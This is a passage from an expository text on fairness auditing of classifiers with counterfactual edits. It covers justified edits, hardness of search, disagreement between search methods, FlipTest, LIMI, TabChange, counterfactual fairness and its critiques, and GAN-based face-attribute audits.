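| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack (gradients) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool (gradients) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| NAE (generative model) | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Each explanation method agreed with the attack that searches in the same way more closely than one would expect, given that the two explanation methods share a purpose. The bounds for the gradient methods assume that the model is roughly linear around the row, so they are less informative about large edits.

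### Whether the new label is correct

Freiesleben accepts that one search can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, but argues that an input is an adversarial example only if the model misclassifies it. Even if a classifier of handwritten digits never made a mistake, a search could still find the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 9, and the new picture would look like a 9. That edit would be a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier would be right to label the picture a 9.

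Other researchers distinguish explanations from attacks by their aim, since an explanation should reveal what changed and an attack should hide it. Freiesleben replies that the same edit can serve either aim, depending on who uses it. Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that the two are formally equivalent and differ in whether the inputs mean anything to people. For example, a person can understand "£4,000 more income" but not a slight change in the brightness of 600 pixels.

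Freiesleben's criterion is hard to apply to a loan application because the correct label depends on whether the applicant would repay, which can't be observed for an invented applicant. An auditor doesn't need the correct label, though, since a flip caused by changing only the sex field shows reliance on that field even if both decisions were wrong. It matters more whether the same flip occurs in rows that resemble those of real applicants.

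### Edits connected to real data

A classifier has to label every possible row, including rows unlike anything in its training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, show how this can create isolated pockets where the label flips for no reason in the data. They call an edit justified if a chain of small steps connects it to a real training example that has the same new label and that the model classifies correctly. Every row along the chain must keep that label. Formally, the chain e₀, e₁, …, e_N runs from the edit e₀ to the training example e_N, with

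- d(eᵢ, eᵢ₊₁) < ε for every step
- f(eᵢ) = f(e₀) for every row

Their test looks for unjustified edits around a given person:

1. Find the nearest correctly classified training example with the other label, and use its distance as a radius.
2. Generate many random rows within that radius and keep those that get the other label.
3. Link rows that are closer together than ε. Any row linked to the training example, directly or through others, is justified.
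4. If some groups of rows remain unconnected, widen the region to the next training example and try again, until each group either connects or stops growing.

Laugel and colleagues then ran three search methods on the people for whom more than a quarter of the nearby edits were unjustified, and checked the edits the methods returned.

| Dataset and classifier | Rows with any unjustified edits nearby | Returned edits that failed, for high-risk rows |
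| --- | --- | --- |
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 30–37% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 17–33% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 0–16% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 0–7% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 2–6% |

The recidivism data are the closest to a fairness audit. Pockets were common there, but the searches seldom returned counterfactuals from them. LORE, which is designed to change few features, did best or tied for best on every dataset.

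A pair found in an isolated pocket still shows direct reliance, but perhaps only at rows unlike any real applicant's. An auditor should therefore report such pairs separately instead of discarding them.

Passing the test does not show that a model relies on a protected attribute. A logistic regression cannot have isolated pockets, so every edit to its inputs passes, whether or not the model penalises women. Laugel and colleagues also mention that adversarial examples seemed to pass in their ongoing experiments. The test can detect an edit that lands far from the data, but it may miss one that crosses the threshold through a tiny, meaningless change.

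### Why exact search is often out of reach

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews when a computer can find the smallest edit efficiently. A computer can do this for linear models and single decision trees, but the problem is NP-hard for the usual kind of neural network and for sets of trees. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

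Artelt and colleagues also prove that finding a nearly optimal answer is hard. Let n be the size of the model and p(n) any polynomial. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter's objective within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best one. This holds for sets of trees, nearest-neighbour models and even neural networks with a single hidden layer. The proof encodes a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables in the model, so that a good enough edit would reveal whether any setting of the variables meets them all.

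These results cover the worst case for models whose features are all yes-or-no. Little is known about continuous features such as income. Artelt and colleagues accept that approximate searches often give useful explanations, but an auditor needs more than that to say that no smaller edit changes race.

An approximate search can change an attribute unnecessarily, as happened with Nadia, and Freiesleben warns that gender can then look like a cause when it is not. The restoration check detects this. But the search can also miss a closer edit that changes race, and checking the returned edit won't reveal that.

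For small edits, the auditor can test every possibility. A model with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion possible rows, but only 4,525 of them differ from a given person's row in one, two or three features. Testing them all would show whether any edit of that size flips the label, and whether any of the edits that do so change race. With 100 features the number rises to 166,750, which is still feasible for a sample of people if queries take little time and money.

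### Different searches and models return different edits

Even an exact search depends on its distance function. Amgoud and Cooper give the example of a classifier that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity, and picks the beach on any hot day. Either "mild" or "freezing" would change that choice, but a search that treats mild as closer to hot than freezing is returns only "mild". An edit that works for one row may also fail for another. On a freezing day, changing the friend's activity from reading to skiing changes the outing from the cinema to the mountains, but on a mild day the classifier picks the cinema even if the friend prefers skiing. Similarly, changing the sex attribute may flip one applicant's decision but not another's.

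Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, warn that such differences between algorithms can make explanations misleading. Random choices within one algorithm matter too. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, trained random forests on Adult and searched for edits with a random version of DiCE. This version copies values from other training rows into the person's row, starting with one feature and adding more as needed, and returns the first edit that flips the label. They used 50 random seeds for training the model and 50 for the search, and averaged the number of changed features over the same 500 people. Changing the search seed affected this average more than changing the model seed did. Switching to another version of DiCE affected the average distance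 and plausibility of the edits more than changing the seed did. Whoever chooses which edits to report can therefore influence what an audit appears to show.

Models can disagree even when they are equally accurate. Laugel and colleagues trained a random forest and a support vector classifier on the same two-feature version of the iris data, and both had 78% test accuracy. The forest had a small pocket of one label surrounded by another, while the support vector classifier had a large region of doubtful labels far from any training example. A search could return an edit that lands in either area, depending on which model the owner happened to choose.

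Tan and colleagues' tests of DensityFlow give some idea of the scale of this disagreement, because two of the older methods they included, CeFlow and Product_mip, made edits using a single neural network. The table shows how often those edits got the intended label across the seven classifiers.

| Dataset | Average accuracy of the classifiers | CeFlow edits | Product_mip edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
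| Adult | 85.8% | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| Compas | 67.5% | 38.5% | 47.9% |
| HELOC | 71.1% | 54.2% | 44.4% |
| Blood | 79.9% | 41.4% | 37.8% |

Some edits may also have failed on the network used to make them, so these figures don't measure only disagreement between models. But Tan and colleagues found that the classifiers disagreed more on the Adult dataset as the data became sparser.

If the auditor can query the bank's own model, an edit that fails on other models is still valid evidence about the bank's model. Disagreement between models is a serious problem when the auditor has to search a stand-in model, or when the bank retrains its classifier after the audit. In either case, the auditor should run the edited rows through the bank's current model before drawing conclusions.

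### Controls for accidental edits

The simplest precaution is to search several times, with different distances and random seeds chosen in advance, and to report every run. If a search has a 20% chance of finding an existing edit that changes race, one run will probably miss it, but ten independent runs have an 89% chance of finding it. More runs also produce more needless changes of race, so each change needs the restoration check.

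A plausibility constraint helps keep the search out of regions with little data. Without its density penalty, DensityFlow did worse by about 17 percentage points on Blood and 9 on Compas, and it also did worse on Adult. Tan and colleagues also varied the amount of random noise used to mark where the real data end. With too little noise, the edits became smaller but less reliable, and the researchers describe them as adversarial examples.

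The same constraint can hide reliance that affects people who are rare in the data, so it makes sense to search both with and without it. If an edit that changes race appears only without the constraint, the auditor can look for real applicants nearby and test their rows directly.

Neither precaution shows whether the classifier is more sensitive to race than to other fields. A classifier may be so unstable that changing almost any field flips some labels. The auditor can measure this by comparing race with an attribute that should have no bearing on the decision. For example, Freiesleben's imaginary loan form includes the applicant's number of pets, which the auditor could convert to a yes-or-no field and edit in the same way as race.

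Suppose a search returns edits for 500 refused applicants, and 60 of them change race while 55 change the pet field. Race hardly stands out by these counts. The auditor then restores each changed value to the original. If the refusal comes back for 45 of the 60 race changes but only 5 of the 55 pet changes, the race changes were necessary far more often than the pet changes.

The comparison also works for attribute edits, as long as the auditor records the direction of each flip. Suppose changing race flips 40 labels in a sample of 1,000 applicants and changing the pet field flips 35. The totals are close, but if 38 of the 40 race flips favour white applicants while the pet flips split 18 to 17, the classifier is treating race differently from an irrelevant detail. Each race flip still counts as direct reliance for that applicant, and the auditor can use the control to judge how much of the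 overall rate is due to general instability.

The control attribute should have the same number of values as the protected attribute, in similar proportions, because a distance scaled by spread puts a rare value farther away. It also must not be a proxy for the protected attribute. If people who own their homes keep more pets, and home ownership differs by race, the pet field carries some information about race and the comparison will understate the classifier's reliance on race.

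### Why pixels need a different kind of search

With photographs, a search for the smallest edit usually finds a change that nobody can see. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that moving one of these numbers across its full range changes the classifier's score by 0.01 on average. Moving every number by one step out of 255, each in the direction that raises the score, would then add about 5.9 points. That could be enough to flip the label, yet the picture would look the same. Maria's row has only three numbers, so tiny changes to them cannot add up in the same way.

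Freiesleben adds that realistic pictures make up a tiny fraction of all possible pixel combinations, and that pictures with different labels tend to be far apart. Near any photograph there are many more unfamiliar combinations than real pictures of another class, so the nearest input with a new label is probably one the model mislabels. In one of the paper's illustrations, the classifier reads a handwritten 0 with random dots around it as a 5.

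Researchers disagree about why these failures exist. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the nearly linear behaviour of many models, which lets small changes add up as in the calculation above. Ilyas and colleagues argued that models learn patterns that really do predict the label but that people don't use. If they are right, an invisible change may point to something the classifier relies on, perhaps even a proxy for sex, but an auditor couldn't tell what it was by looking at the picture.

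The restoration check doesn't help here because no pixel records a person's sex, so there is no value to restore. Browne and Swift conclude that explaining such a model satisfactorily requires a way to interpret what its internal layers represent. Freiesleben thinks this requirement is too strong and points to methods that make apparently meaningful image edits without interpreting those layers, for example by comparing regions of the image with those of a differently classified one.

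*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) keeps the attack but stops it from changing pixels independently. The attack instead searches a much shorter representation of the image, which a generative model turns back into pixels. A small step in that representation changes many pixels together, in ways the generative model learned from real images, so the result is more likely to be a change a person can see and describe, such as a different hairstyle or a wider smile.

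## What else should change when a protected attribute changes

An auditor must choose which details to change together in a table row, just as in an image. After changing "woman" to "man", the auditor can leave the rest of the row alone, adjust the features that usually accompany the attribute, or adjust only the features that the attribute affects. Each option tests the classifier's response to a different change, so the resulting labels may differ.

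### One applicant, three altered rows

Suppose the bank drops its penalties for women and for employment gaps. It now gives one point for each £1,000 of income and two for each year in the current job, and still approves anyone who scores at least 50. Nadia, who earns £36,000 and has five years in her job, scores 36 + 10 = 46, so the bank refuses her.

A plain flip changes Nadia's recorded sex and nothing else. The formula has no sex field, so her score stays at 46.

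A statistical adjustment uses the averages for the men and women who apply. Suppose the women average £32,000 in income and four years in their jobs, while the men average £37,000 and six years. Nadia is £4,000 and one year above the women's averages. A man equally far above the men's averages earns £41,000, has seven years in his job and scores 41 + 14 = 55, so the bank approves him.

A causal alteration requires an explanation of why the averages differ. Suppose employers pay women £3,000 less than men with the same time in the job. Suppose also that the male applicants have longer in their jobs only because the bank advertised the loan at an engineering firm whose long-serving staff are mostly men. Income in thousands of pounds then follows

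income = 28 + years + 3 · man + u

where "man" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and u stands for everything else that affects a person's pay. For Nadia, u = 36 − 28 − 5 = 3. As a man with the same u and the same five years, she would have earned 28 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 39, or £39,000, and scored 49. The bank would still have refused her.

| Alteration | Income | Years in job | Score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
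| Plain flip | £36,000 | 5 | 46 | refuse |
| Statistical | £41,000 | 7 | 55 | approve |
| Causal | £39,000 | 5 | 49 | refuse |

The plain flip shows that the formula does not rely on sex directly, but that result was guaranteed because the formula has no sex field to change. The result would be the same however heavily the formula relied on proxies.

In the statistical row, the bank approves a man whose position among the men matches Nadia's among the women. Six of his nine extra points come from the men's longer time in their jobs, which in this example reflects where the bank advertised.

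The causal row shows whether the bank would have approved Nadia had she been a man all along. She would still have missed approval by one point, but the score of a woman with £37,000 and five years would rise from 47 to 50, enough for approval. The formula therefore relies on sex through income, even though Nadia's label does not change.

The causal result depends on why the women have two years fewer. If the reason is that employers dismiss women sooner, then Nadia should gain two years as well. Her income becomes £41,000 and her score 55, the same as in the statistical row. Both explanations fit the applicants' records equally well, so more records of the same kind cannot show which is right.

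### Matching each woman with a man

Shifting everyone by the difference in averages works badly when the groups differ in more than their averages. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) instead pairs each woman with a man so that the pairing reproduces the whole distribution of male applicants and keeps the total distance between partners as small as possible. This pairing is called an optimal transport map. When the two distributions have the same shape, the map reduces to the shift used for Nadia.

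An exact pairing of real people changes a lot from one sample to the next. Black and colleagues therefore approximate it with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator G produces rows and a discriminator D learns to tell them from real ones. Their generator takes a woman's row x and minimizes

(1/n) Σ D(G(x)) + (λ/n) Σ c(x, G(x))

D is high for rows that look fake, so the first term pushes the output towards realistic male rows. The second term penalizes the distance c between the woman and her counterpart.

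The auditor then runs both rows through the classifier and collects the women whose label differs from their counterpart's. Black and colleagues call this group the flipset and split it into women who do better than their counterparts and women who do worse. They also rank the features by how much and how consistently their values differ between the women and their counterparts.

Black and colleagues also tested an invented hiring dataset with two features, work experience and hair length. The classifier doesn't take gender as an input, so flipping gender alone would not change its decisions. They trained it with an existing method for equalizing hiring rates, and it hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women. But among 10,000 women, 1,215 were hired while their male counterparts were rejected, and 715 were rejected while their male counterparts were hired. The women in the first group had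 much longer hair than their counterparts (by 1.6 standard deviations), and those in the second had much less experience (by 1.3). The classifier's weights, 1.4 for hair length and 1.2 for experience, confirm that it uses both features.

These counts include some error from the generator. If the pairing were exact, the sizes of the flipset's two parts would differ by about 300, the difference in the number hired, but they differ by 500. When Black and colleagues mapped a distribution onto itself, which should produce no flips, they found 167 in one direction and 148 in the other.

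They also built a deliberately biased classifier from Chicago police data. It uses only age and number of drug arrests to mark people as likely to be involved in a shooting. Of the 3,683 Black people it marked as high risk, 1,290 had white counterparts it marked as low risk. Only 4 of the 37,877 Black people it marked as low risk had white counterparts it marked as high risk. The feature ranking put drug arrests, the source of the planted bias, at the top.

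Matching whole distributions can also create misleading pairs. Among people whose true risk was high, the white group was small and almost entirely young, so the method had to pair some older Black people with young white people. The classifier rated the white counterparts as riskier because of their age.

Black and colleagues see a flipset as a starting point for investigation, because a business necessity, for example, may justify a difference between groups. They acknowledge that a flipset does not show that gender or race caused the different labels. They also accept that comparing people with the same number of arrests makes more sense if arrests are a strong indicator of reoffending. A statistical adjustment removes the whole difference between groups, including any part that a decision-maker could justify using.

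### A realistic row and its unrealistic twin

Software testers have mostly kept the plain flip and tried to improve the rows they start from. ADF's gradient steps, for instance, can leave a row unlike any real person's. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, search the latent codes of a GAN trained on the real data instead. Their tool, LIMI, works as follows:

1. Generate a million rows from random latent codes and record the classifier's label for each.
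2. Fit a flat boundary in the latent space between codes that lead to approval and codes that lead to refusal.
3. Move each code z straight onto that boundary, to z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w, where w is the boundary's unit normal and b its offset.
4. Take two more codes, 0.3 units to either side of z₀, because the real boundary is not flat.
5. Turn the three codes into rows, change the protected attribute in each, and stop at the first whose label flips.

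Xiao and colleagues scored how closely the discriminatory rows matched the real data by averaging the similarity of single columns and of pairs of columns. LIMI's rows scored 80% to 83% on four datasets, and ADF's scored 64% to 74%. LIMI also generated far more discriminatory rows than EIDIG within an hour, although Quan and colleagues later found the reverse under a different budget.

Using unrealistic rows can also distort estimates of how often a classifier relies directly on a protected attribute. In the Adult dataset, changing race flipped the label for 7.1% of random rows but 16.3% of real ones. Changing age flipped it for 10.7% of random rows and 26.9% of real ones. An audit that used only random rows would have underestimated both rates by more than half.

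LIMI makes only one row of each pair realistic. Its last step changes only the protected column, so a married man's counterfactual can be a woman whose relationship column still reads "husband". Xiao and colleagues defend this method by reporting that attributes in their datasets have average correlations of only 0.05 to 0.10. But a low average can include a few strong correlations, and the rank correlation they used means little for categories whose number codes have no natural order.

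Photographs have no gender column, so they fit a second boundary between male and female faces and reflect the latent code across it. Unlike flipping a column, this can also change anything that the generator links with gender. A smile detector's label changed in about 5,000 of 50,000 test cases.

### Rebuilding the row around a new value

A conditional autoencoder can make a similar adjustment to a table row. An encoder compresses the row into a latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the row from that code and the person's sex. To alter the row, the auditor keeps the code and gives the decoder the other sex. But the code may still contain traces of the original sex, which lead to needless changes elsewhere in the row.

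Dahal and Kacker (2026), in *TabChange*, first check whether any such adjustment is necessary. They measure the mutual information between the protected attribute A and each other feature X:

I(A; X) = Σ p(a, x) · log [ p(a, x) / (p(a) · p(x)) ]

This measure is zero when knowing one value gives no information about the other. In Adult it is 0.27 for sex and relationship, but only 0.10 for race and native country. If no feature exceeds 0.1, TabChange uses a plain flip. Otherwise it trains an encoder and decoder against a discriminator that predicts the attribute from the latent code. The encoder learns to prevent correct predictions while the decoder learns to rebuild the row, so the code keeps as much as possible about the person except the attribute. The decoder then adds the new value.

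The experiments compared TabChange with a conditional autoencoder and a diffusion model on six real datasets and one synthetic dataset, Simple, which has very strong links between features. An altered row counts as natural if it satisfies rules mined from the data. The table shows how often each method produced a natural row that was also at least as close to the original as any other method's.

| Dataset and attribute | What TabChange did | Autoencoder | Diffusion | TabChange |
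| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, race | plain flip | 0.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Compas, race | plain flip | 12.2% | 3.8% | 100% |
| Compas, sex | plain flip | 12.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% |
| German credit, age | plain flip | 32% | 10.5% | 43% |
| German credit, sex | plain flip | 37.5% | 7.5% | 45% |
| Adult, sex | rebuilt row | 32.8% | 4.8% | 63.9% |
| NLSB, sex | rebuilt row | 28.6% | 2.3% | 69.5% |
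| Simple, sex | rebuilt row | 32.2% | 24.7% | 44.1% |
| Simple, race | rebuilt row | 49.5% | 26.1% | 26.8% |
| ACS Public Coverage, sex | rebuilt row | 97.4% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Bank marketing, age | rebuilt row | 11% | 85.3% | 3.8% |

TabChange ranked first in eight of the eleven cases, but five of those eight were plain flips. A plain flip changes only one feature, so it will usually rank first for smallest change unless it breaks a rule. In the other six cases, TabChange rebuilt the row, and it ranked first in three of them.

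The German credit results also cast doubt on the threshold. Neither age nor sex had mutual information above 0.04 with any other feature, yet more than half of the flipped rows broke a mined rule. Testing features one at a time can miss a link that involves several of them. The dataset has only 1,000 rows, so some of the rules may also reflect chance patterns.

Dahal and Kacker evaluated the altered rows but not classifiers' predictions on them. If the label flips when an auditor uses such a row, the auditor still has to find out why. The restoration check can help. If the label stays flipped after the auditor restores the original sex, the changes in the accompanying features were enough on their own to flip it.

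### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, made the causal answer precise. They use a structural causal model, which consists of background factors U that nothing in the model affects, observed features, and an equation that computes each feature from its causes. A classifier is counterfactually fair to a person with features x and protected attribute a if

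P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every label y and every other value a′. Ŷ(A←a′) is the label the person would get if the attribute were a′ and the equations determined the rest. The condition is the same on both sides because both describe the same person.

Working out the right-hand side takes three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer the person's background factors from the observed row. For Nadia, this gave u = 3.
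2. **Action:** replace the attribute with its new value.
3. **Prediction:** recompute every feature that depends on it, then run the classifier.

If the row does not determine the background factors exactly, the first step gives a range of likely values, and the result is a probability.

A plain flip can pass a model that this test fails, and vice versa. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Pricing by the car's colour alone passes a plain flip because race is not an input, but members of that race pay more for a preference unrelated to accidents.

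Adding race to the formula can fix it. In the simplest linear version, let preference for red be X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that race and U is aggressiveness. A price based on X − A then depends only on U. A plain flip of A, with X held fixed, changes this price, but changing A and recomputing X does not, so the formula is counterfactually fair. An auditor who treated any price change under a plain flip as unfair would reject a formula that charges people only for aggressive driving.

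Kusner and colleagues also used records of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that an unobserved quantity, knowledge, affects college grades, entrance exam scores and first-year law school grades, and that race and sex affect all three as well. College grades, for example, follow

GPA ~ Normal(b + w_K · K + w_R · R + w_S · S, σ)

where K is knowledge, R is race, S is sex and the w's are weights estimated from the data. They inferred each student's knowledge, changed race or sex, and generated new grades and scores. Predictions shifted with race even for a model that had neither race nor sex as an input, though less than for a model that had both. They hardly moved with sex, because the fitted links from sex to grades and scores were weak.

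Black and colleagues tried their matching method on the same data and got almost the same result. For a classifier that sorts students into the top and bottom halves, the causal alteration improved 811 predictions and matching improved 835, and neither made any prediction worse. This agreement does not confirm the causal model, because the model makes knowledge independent of race and so attributes the entire racial difference in grades and scores to race, which is the same difference that matching removes.

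Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable would not generally show which set is right. They recommend treating a causal model as provisional. A program can learn the graph from data, but the result may be no more reliable. The program that Du and Chen used assumes linear relationships, and it produced the graph in which age influences gender through marital status.

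Other methods avoid drawing a full graph. *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning* (Rehill, 2023) predicts each ordinary feature from the protected attributes and keeps only the part left over. For Nadia, subtracting the women's averages leaves £4,000 and one year, and adding the men's averages gives the statistical row again. Rehill justifies removing the whole group difference on ethical grounds. Because past research mistook social disadvantage for innate difference, Rehill argues that it is safest to assume gaps between groups come from errors in measurement or modelling.

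RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, needs no altered row at all. Its researchers train a second model to predict the protected attribute, then use that model's gradient g as the direction in which a row would move if the attribute changed. With f as the classifier's gradient, the test score is the absolute value of

(f · g) / ‖g‖²

This resembles the prediction sensitivity of Maughan and colleagues, but the products keep their signs, so two proxies with opposite effects can cancel each other out. On synthetic data with a known amount of bias, fair models' decisions scored zero. On real data, the second model learns correlations, so a high score is statistical evidence, not a causal finding.

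### Whether sex can change on its own

All of these alterations assume that a person's sex could be different while something about the person stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this assumption rests on a misunderstanding of what sex is as a social category.

In the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate programmes accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments; it arose overall because women more often applied to more competitive departments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as a causal graph, with one arrow from sex to admission and another path through the choice of department. The direct effect of sex is the change in admissions when sex changes and the department stays fixed.

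That calculation relies on modularity, the assumption that each arrow is a separate mechanism that one could change without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that sex does not exist as a social category apart from patterns such as the belief that mathematics is a male subject. They argue that this belief is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society, not an effect of a separate trait.

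They compare sex with religion. Beliefs and practices such as papal infallibility and Sunday Mass make up Catholicism rather than result from it. In a modular graph, every Catholic could attend synagogue on Saturday instead of Mass, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. They also point out that removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule does not show how water behaves without it, because what remains is a hydroxide ion.

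If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the causal row in Nadia's table rests on a conceptual mistake. Lower pay, career breaks after childbirth and employers' expectations would be part of what being a woman means where she lives. Removing them one by one would leave a bodily trait with no more social meaning than shoe size, rather than isolate her sex. That social meaning is what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong and not just an irrational use of a physical detail, so a method that removes it removes what the auditor set out to detect. The two also find the same mistake in talk of proxies, in statistical adjustment and in most interpretations of paired testing.

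Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, also question what counterfactual claims mean. They imagine Nora, whose mortgage application fails, and the claim that she would have got the loan had she not been Latina. Under one standard theory, this claim is true if Nora gets the loan in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she is not Latina. But similarity is vague, and the claim can be true under one ranking of the worlds and false under another. Nadia's three rows are a small example, since each keeps different things fixed and their labels conflict. Kasirzadeh and Smart also cite an earlier article in which Kohler-Hausmann argued that the counterfactual causal model is the wrong way to detect discrimination in both law and social science.

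### Changing a record, not a person

One reply is that an audit does not have to change anyone's sex. Kusner and colleagues say that an experiment with randomized names on job applications alters only one aspect of race, which they call "race perception". The researcher changes what an employer reads, and the applicant need not exist. The point is clearer with software, since the bank's original formula had a sex field, and changing its value left every other field as it was. Modularity holds there because the program treats the fields as separate inputs, whether or not the attributes they record can be separated in society.

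Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept much of this. They agree that one can easily tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and see how the decision-maker responds. They object to generalizing from that result to the effect of being Catholic. The meaning of a name or a recorded sex comes from everything people associate with it and can change with the rest of the record.

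This reply supports the plain flip but does little to justify the other alterations, which depend on claims about what else would differ if a person's sex were different. For those, Kusner and colleagues argue that "changing race" is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. This answers the objection that nobody can manipulate race, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because deciding which changes to include already requires an account of what race is.

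In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) hold the person's protected attribute and all the equations fixed, and ask which different background conditions would explain a different decision. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual. Because it doesn't intervene on race or sex, it doesn't need to assume modularity.

In an example from Bynum and colleagues, an employer hires every majority applicant but hires minority applicants only if their qualifications exceed a threshold. Suppose we imagine versions of each applicant whose qualifications vary freely, following a standard normal distribution, and set the threshold at zero. The versions of a minority applicant who get the job have average qualifications of about 0.8, compared with zero for a majority applicant. Bynum and colleagues call a decision rule unequal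 when such distributions differ, and they also compare the effort people need to reach a different result.

For Nadia, the auditor can keep her a woman with five years in her job and ask how much u would have to rise. She needs another four points, so u must go from 3 to 7. A male applicant with the same u and five years in his job earns £39,000, so his u only has to go from 3 to 4. Comparing the two shows a disadvantage that the plain flip did not show, and it doesn't require imagining Nadia as a man.

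It still leaves the auditor to decide which background conditions may vary. The income equation also separates sex from u, and a critic could object that this split repeats the original mistake. Bynum and colleagues themselves ask whether a measure of qualifications reflects only relevant ability or also a person's access to resources, a question that cannot be answered with an equation.

### Claims that survive the objection

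The safest claim is that changing the recorded sex, with the other inputs fixed, changes the classifier's label. This claim is only about the classifier, so it does not depend on any theory of sex or race. The auditor should describe the result as direct reliance on recorded sex, not as the effect of being a woman.

An auditor can defend a claim about a proxy by splitting it into parts that others can check. For example, others can check from the formula that the score rises with income, and from the applicant data that women who apply earn less than men. Together, these facts show that the formula turns a difference in pay into a difference in scores. Similarly, an auditor can defend a FlipTest result as a comparison between groups under a stated distance function.

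The claim "The bank would have approved Nadia if she had been a man" is much weaker. At best it holds under a particular set of equations, which the auditor should publish along with the results under alternative equations. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the claim has no clear meaning, so better data would not help. The same doubt applies to dividing the gap between men's and women's approval rates into a part due to sex itself and a part due to careers.

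An audit can establish that a classifier relies directly on a protected attribute without settling whether that reliance is wrong, as with the insurer's formula. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would have auditors start by mapping the practices and beliefs that make up a category, so that people can argue about which uses of it are unjust.

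## Editing a face attribute and recording the classifier's response

An auditor can test an image classifier by making a second picture of the same person that differs from the first in one respect, then running both pictures through the classifier. Early audits made the second picture with GANs, while most recent ones use diffusion models. FlipTest and LIMI also use GANs for tabular data.

### A direction through the latent codes

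Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, audited a classifier that decides whether a face is smiling. The classifier and the generator both learned from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "young", "heavy makeup" and "no beard". The audit has six steps:

1. Train a GAN whose generator G turns a latent code z, here a list of 128 random numbers, into a face of 128 by 128 pixels.
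2. Train an encoder E to work backwards from a face to its code, by making E(G(z)) as close to z as possible.
3. Use the encoder to get the codes of 800 photographs with an attribute, such as heavy makeup, and 800 without it.
4. Fit a flat boundary between the two groups of codes. The direction d points straight across this boundary and has length 1.
5. Generate a face G(z) from a random code, then an edited face G(z + λd), with λ between −1 and 1. Positive values add makeup and negative values remove it.
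6. Run both faces through the classifier f and compare the results.

If codes had only two numbers, the makeup direction might be (0.8, 0.6). A face with the code (0.5, −0.5) would move to (1.3, 0.1) at λ = 1. The generator would draw a whole new face from that code, so features other than the lips and eyes could change too.

The score sensitivity is the average change in the classifier's score:

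S(d) = average over z of [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

The classification sensitivity does the same for the label y, which is 1 ("smiling") if the score is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise:

S_y(d) = average over z of [y(G(z + d)) − y(G(z))]

Flips in opposite directions cancel in the second formula. If an edit changed the classifier's label from "not smiling" to "smiling" for 60 of 1,000 faces and the other way for 50, the classification sensitivity would be only 0.01, although 110 labels had changed. Denton and colleagues therefore also calculate the two flip rates separately.

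The edits to youth, blond hair, stubble and heavy makeup each flipped some labels, although the mouths looked nearly identical before and after. The score changed roughly in proportion to λ, and most for faces whose scores started between 0.3 and 0.7. To check that the classifier was not just erratic on generated faces, the researchers drew random codes from lines between pairs of smiling faces. The classifier labelled 98% of the resulting faces as smiling.

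The classifier's errors on real photographs show the same pattern for makeup. It mistook 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup for smiling ones, compared with 12.3% of those without. It missed the smile on 4.1% of smiling faces with heavy makeup and 9.8% of those without. These error rates cannot show that makeup causes the differences, because people who wear heavy makeup also differ from others in hair, age and sex.

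Moving a face along the makeup direction sometimes also changed the person's hair or added or removed a beard, because these features are correlated in CelebA. The researchers had tried to limit this by balancing the smiling and gender labels before fitting each direction. They acknowledged that a large sensitivity can still mean that the classifier responds to makeup or to something else the edit changed. They suggested asking people which differences they notice between the two faces, but at this stage relied on their own inspection.

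### Why they did not edit gender

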